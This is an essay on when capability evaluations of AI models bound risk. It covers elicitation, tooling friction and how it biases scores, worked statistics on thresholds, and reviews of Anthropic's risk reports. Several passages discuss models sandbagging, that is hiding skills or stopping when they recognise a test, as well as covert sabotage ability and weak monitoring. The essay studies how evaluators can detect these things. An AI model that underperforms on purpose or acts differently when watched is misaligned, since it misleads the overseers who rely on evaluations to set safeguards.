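*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, distinguishes two uses of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could get out of the model by prompting it, building a scaffold or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not.

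To test what attackers could get a model to do, the developer hires a team to stand in for them and argues that the team is at least as capable. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. The argument becomes outdated as scaffolds and training methods improve, so a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test from time to time. A developer that has published the model can't withdraw it, and no team can stand in for every researcher who might work on it later.

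The second job has no human attacker to compare with. Suppose a model recognises the planted secret in the invoicing task as part of a test and stops before reaching it. It might carry on in a real company's network. Even a hundred excellent contractors could fail to elicit that ability if none of them found what triggers it.

Redwood Research describes some evidence that would count against sandbagging, such as scores that follow the trend of earlier models and are high on easy tasks and low on hard ones. A model that hides one skill will probably break this pattern, and one that hides many gives the developer more chances to train the habit away. But this evidence is weak for skills where nobody knows what score to expect. An unusual pattern is also ambiguous, because broken tasks and unsuitable scaffolds can cause one too. GPT-5.4's poor score in CORE-Agent might have looked suspicious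 if nobody had found the broken links. It makes sense to rule out friction first, since it is much easier to check.

If doubt remains, the developer can fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks similar to those in the test. This should expose sandbagging if the model also holds back on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Redwood argues that a few examples may be enough because models can easily learn to stop holding back, much as a little training removes refusals.

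Each condition can fail. If ten dangerous tasks are split into five for training and five for testing, a model might hold back on just one task, and that task might be in the test half. If people write the training examples, the model may learn to work as a person would, which can be worse than its own best approach. If it learns by trial and error, it can avoid ever trying the strategy that would succeed, so the training has nothing to reward. People can get around this by suggesting strategies, if they can think of the right one.

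Fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it didn't have, which would invalidate a test of whether it had been sandbagging. This isn't a problem for a claim about an attacker who can retrain the model, because that attacker could also add a skill that takes only a little training.

A developer can test an elicitation method on a model deliberately made to underperform. METR suggests including a password-locked model among the checks, and Redwood recommends trying several kinds of hidden ability. If the method recovers the known score each time, it is more likely to work on a model that hides an ability without having been deliberately made to. It may still fail, because that model may hide the ability differently from the test models. Researchers also chose abilities they had already seen at full strength, so these tests can't show whether the method would find an ability no one has observed.

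## Drawing a safety conclusion from an imperfect score

Evaluators rarely find every fault, so developers usually have to make decisions with a score that is partly wrong. A developer might want to conclude that a model is below a capability threshold, that it is above one, or that capability is rising at a certain rate, and a fault that invalidates one of these conclusions may not affect another.

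Suppose the threshold is a 40% success rate on a set of network attacks, and broken tools spoil a third of the attempts. If the model still succeeds in 50% of all attempts, it is above the threshold, and working tools could only have raised its score. If it succeeds in 10%, we can't conclude that it is below the threshold, because it might have reached 43% with working tools.

### The direction of each error

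| Confound | Effect on the score | Conclusion it damages most |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, missing or unfamiliar tools | Too low | Below a threshold |
| A scaffold that suits the model badly | Too low | Below a threshold |
| A small token or time limit | Too low, often more so for newer models | Below a threshold |
| A grader that rejects correct answers | Too low | Below a threshold |
| Refusals or deliberate underperformance | Too low | Below a threshold |
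| Leaked answers and shortcuts | Too high | Above a threshold |
| A grader that accepts wrong answers | Too high | Above a threshold |
| Reporting the best of several noisy scores | Too high | Above a threshold |
| A scaffold that does part of the task | Too high for the model alone | Above a threshold |
| Targets without defenders | Too high for real attacks | Above a threshold |
| Tools or budgets that improve between tests | Too high for later models | Rate of progress |
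| Tasks that are too easy for the best models | Too low for later models | Rate of progress |

An evaluator with limited time should therefore read mostly failures before reporting that a model is below a threshold, and mostly passes before reporting that it is above one. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold may release it without the safeguards it needs, whereas one who wrongly concludes that it is above spends money on unnecessary safeguards and delays a useful product.

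### How better tools can look like better models

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in January and it scores 20%. In December, a newer model scores 44%, but the evaluator has also improved the scaffold. Rerunning the January model in the December scaffold gives 32%, so half of the 24-point rise came from the scaffold. Running the December model in the old scaffold would give a second estimate, which could differ because some models gain more from a new scaffold than others.

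The effect on a time horizon is easy to calculate. Suppose friction reduces every model's measured horizon to a fraction *c* of its true value. If *c* never changes, every point on the graph moves down by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. If *c* changes, then:

measured doublings = true doublings + log₂(*c* at the end / *c* at the start)

If the true horizon doubles every six months, it doubles twice in a year. If better tools also raise *c* from a quarter to a half over that year, the measured horizon doubles three times, and the doubling time appears to be four months. A fixed token budget can make the doubling time appear longer than it is, because it often limits newer models more.

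In late 2025, METR found a case where the friction seems to have been constant across two models. It had estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, and then identified seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the estimate by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised the estimate for the older GPT-5 by just as much. The faulty tasks had made both horizons too short without affecting the comparison between the models.

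UK AISI uses a fixed scaffold and token cap to measure its trend on hacking tasks, so better tools don't contribute to it. Its estimate of the doubling time still fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The hacking and software estimates are close, which makes it less likely that the trend comes from one set of tools.

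A fixed scaffold doesn't guarantee constant friction, though. If developers have trained newer models more heavily on command-line tools, those models will lose fewer points to tooling problems in the same scaffold, and the trend in scores will partly reflect better tool use. An evaluator can check this by comparing how often each generation makes malformed calls, or by giving every model a harmless control task that uses the same tools.

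The version of the model matters too, and a trend line that gives only the model's name would hide changes between versions. After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in development. The new checkpoint completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. That difference could easily be luck, but the new checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

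### A hundred attempts and a 20% threshold

The simplest way to deal with friction in a single score is to work out how much it could matter. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks. Ten pass, 60 fail because the model lacks the skill, and 30 fail through friction. The success rate depends on what the evaluator does with those 30:

| Treatment of the 30 friction failures | Calculation | Success rate |
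|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Drop them | 10 / 70 | 14% |
| Count them as successes | 40 / 100 | 40% |

Without friction, the model would have passed between 10 and 40 of these attempts. If the developer's threshold is 20%, the result is inconclusive. The observed 10% and the adjusted 14% are both below the threshold, but the model would have reached it if ten of the 30 spoiled attempts had passed.

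Dropping the friction failures assumes that they would have passed at the same rate as the other 70 attempts, which would mean about four more passes. That estimate could be too low if, for example, the scaffold crashes whenever an agent logs in as an administrator, because only attempts that were going well would crash. The estimate could also be too high, because agents that are already struggling may run more commands and meet more faults. In Anthropic's study of server memory, most of the attempts that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed anyway.

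The 10% and 40% bounds also assume that the evaluator sorted the attempts correctly. If ten of the 60 skill failures were caused by a fault that nobody noticed, the upper bound is 50%. If three of the ten passes came from leaked answers, the lower bound is 7%. Even with perfect sorting and independent attempts, sampling error at the 95% confidence level widens the range to about 6% to 50%.

The same data could be enough with a different threshold. If it were 60%, the model would be below it however the 30 attempts had turned out, so repairing the tools would be a waste of time. The evaluator can check this before fixing anything by adding the friction failures to the passes and seeing whether the total reaches the threshold.

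With a 20% threshold, the evaluator has to repair and rerun the tasks. Suppose the friction came from faults that spoiled all ten attempts at each of three tasks. The evaluator fixes the faults and runs 30 new attempts. If 15 pass, the overall score is 25%, and the 14% estimate from dropping those tasks was far too low. If three pass, the overall score is 13%, close to that estimate.

Even 13% isn't quite low enough to show that the model is below 20%, because the 95% interval for 13 passes in 100 attempts reaches about 21%. More attempts would now help, because if the rate stayed at 13% over 400 attempts, the interval would reach only 17%. Without the repairs, 400 attempts with the same faults would still have given bounds of roughly 10% and 40%.

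### Checking the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Few real evaluations divide as neatly as this, and outsiders often have to judge a claim without being able to rerun the tests. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the claim with the public evidence, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

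For exploitation, the researchers combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks.

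The researchers also corrected for impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 real vulnerabilities, and a model passes a task by exploiting one to run code of its choice. The benchmark's designers estimated that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow this, so Epoch AI set the maximum score at 65%, or about 584 vulnerabilities. A model that exploited 292 of them would therefore score 50% instead of 33%. The true maximum was uncertain, but the index hardly changed when the researchers used any maximum of 50% or more. OpenAI had changed the setup of its own hacking puzzles between o3 and GPT-5, so the researchers kept the old and new results separate.

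Many of the scores still came from developers testing their own models, so better scaffolds could explain some of the gain. Scaffolds are unlikely to explain all of it, because Mythos Preview also exceeded UK AISI's trend when the institute tested it with a simple scaffold and a capped budget.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Twenty-one notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The increase may therefore partly reflect spending rather than a more capable model, just as a rising trend in scores may partly reflect better scaffolds.

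The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already scanned, provided a test with less room for that effect. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. Tooling friction is unlikely to undermine the first conclusion, since broken tools could only have hidden some of the model's skill. Testing Mythos Preview and an older model on the same unaudited software with the same budget would help settle the second.

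### Whether friction protects the public

Friction arguably belongs in the score. Criminals also have scripts that crash, too little memory and models that mangle commands, and few of them employ engineers to fix these problems. Agents also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. METR noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks without defenders, so it concluded only that the model can exploit weakly secured systems. It plans further tests on hardened and monitored networks. A score from repaired tasks on an undefended network may well overstate the danger to a real company.

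But attackers can repair their tools. Once one person fixes a scaffold and publishes it, everyone else can download it. GPT-5.4's success rate on the repaired CORE-Bench tasks rose from 51% to 95% when researchers moved it to a freely available scaffold. Attackers can also try again. Suppose friction cuts the success rate of an attack from 40% to 10%. Somebody who attacks ten similar companies still has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one, compared with 99% without the friction. Each success now takes about four times as many attempts on average, which might deter a petty criminal but probably not a government.

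The protection can also disappear after release. A developer might measure a 10% success rate in March and release the model, and in June somebody might publish a scaffold that raises the rate to 40%. The developer can then restrict access only if it hasn't published the model's weights. Redwood Research suggests that developers try to forecast such improvements as well as rerun their evaluations to catch them.

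Whether friction supports a safety conclusion depends largely on where it comes from. Unusual software, security monitoring and strong passwords belong to the target, and an attacker can't remove them by downloading a better scaffold. They are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks, but an evaluator should include them in the test and measure their effect. A bug in the evaluator's scaffold is a poor substitute for a security team, because it stops attempts that a defender would have missed and lets through many that a defender would have caught. Friction in the attacker's own tools is at best evidence about what an unskilled person could do soon after release.

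### What the rules require

Besides its standard for elicitation, the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities the evaluation failed to bring out, for improvements after the assessment, and for people getting around the safeguards. The code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

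Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, evaluators try to approximate everything the attacker in question could get out of the model. They use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they may add fine-tuning if the company plans to publish the model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 also calls for suitable scaffolding. The company creates a margin by setting an alert threshold that should warn it if a model could reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests.

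Under Anthropic's earlier policy, its researchers were supposed to show that they could not elicit dangerous results with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. In May 2025, the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. In effect, it treated an inconclusive result as if the model were above the threshold, which would also be the cautious response to the hypothetical range of 10% to 40%.

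Anthropic has since replaced that policy with version 3.0, under which it publishes periodic risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automating AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A reader comparing ratings across two successive reports therefore has to check whether the thresholds changed as well as the model.

### A safety margin in numbers

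METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a margin can work. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on the internet without human help. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, then looked for reasons the estimate might be too low. Counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, slightly more than excluding the faulty tasks did. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold did worse than METR's, with a horizon of less than an hour.

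None of these checks changed the conclusion, because METR had left some room for error. It projected the trend forward at a pessimistic growth rate and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using similar models internally before the release. The projected time horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that a 20-hour horizon would still be too short for either danger.

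The room for error is the gap between the projection and the 20-hour limit. If friction had cut the measured horizon by a quarter, the corrected projection would be about 18 hours, still under the limit. If friction had halved it, the corrected projection would be about 27 hours, and METR could not have drawn the same conclusion. The conclusion also depends on a 20-hour horizon being safe, which METR believes because, in its experience, agents do worse in real work than in tests. METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance that it had shared any elicitation method known to improve performance drastically.

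METR also might not have been able to recognise a model with a 20-hour horizon using these tasks. It calculated a score for an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done on that task. The imaginary agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

METR (2026) ran into this limit in June, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities from the tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the trend from earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and the mistakes it had seen the model make. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving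 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company's best task-based evaluations of research ability had saturated (scores were too close to the maximum to be informative). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

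Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

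This makes the low rating depend heavily on a claim that the models lack certain abilities, the kind of claim that tooling friction undermines most. Anthropic argues in part that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the report acknowledges as a limitation that these may be stronger than the company believes. If a model failed a test of covert sabotage because the tools were unfamiliar, it would look safer than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reader would need the details of the failures to rule it out.

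Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They didn't measure the capabilities again, so if friction had lowered the scores in that report, the error would have carried over into their review. Their agreement is better evidence that Anthropic's reasoning led to a plausible conclusion than that its scores were correct.

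METR had much more access when it examined automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A low risk rating and a result below a threshold are therefore different conclusions, and evidence for one may not support the other.

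### What a report has to disclose

Readers can't judge such conclusions without knowing how the evaluator reached them. Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argued in September that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify, so talk of auditing such claims is premature (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic's August report sets out its misalignment argument as a series of numbered claims, which helps. But a claim that a model is "unlikely" to have "strong" abilities is still hard to test unless the company also says what result would have counted against it.

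To judge a claim that a model is below a threshold, a reader needs at least:

- The threshold, the attacker the claim covers, and whether that attacker could retrain the model.
- The exact checkpoint, scaffold version, tools, reasoning settings and limits on tokens, time and memory.
- The number of tasks, attempts and passes, with a count of failures by cause, including those the evaluator could not explain.
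- Every repair, rerun and exclusion, with the score before and after it.
- The results at several token budgets and in at least one other scaffold.
- The amount of work that went into elicitation, what the evaluator tried without success, and why the safety margin is large enough.
- Any assurance from the developer that the evaluator did not check.

In the example with 100 attempts, a report that gave only the pass rate would show 10% against a 20% threshold and seem conclusive. If it also gave the 30 friction failures, a reader could calculate the upper bound of 40%.

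Readers also need a way to check the sorting. METR recommends that evaluators write a short explanation of every failed attempt on the test set, so that a third party can compare it with the transcript. The EU code asks companies to give regulators at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. If a fault had spoiled 30 of 100 attempts, five random transcripts would include at least one spoiled attempt about 84% of the time, compared with about 23% if it had spoiled only five. Five samples will therefore usually reveal a widespread fault, but they are too few to estimate accurately how many attempts it spoiled.

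Companies have reasons to keep some of this secret. Published tasks can end up in training data, and a detailed account of how to elicit hacking skill could help attackers. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

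An outside reviewer with full access can partly make up for such gaps, but only by reporting what the developer removed and whether the conclusion depends on it. In their October review of the misalignment rating, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but requested only minor changes. They also reported that examples missing from the public version had made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
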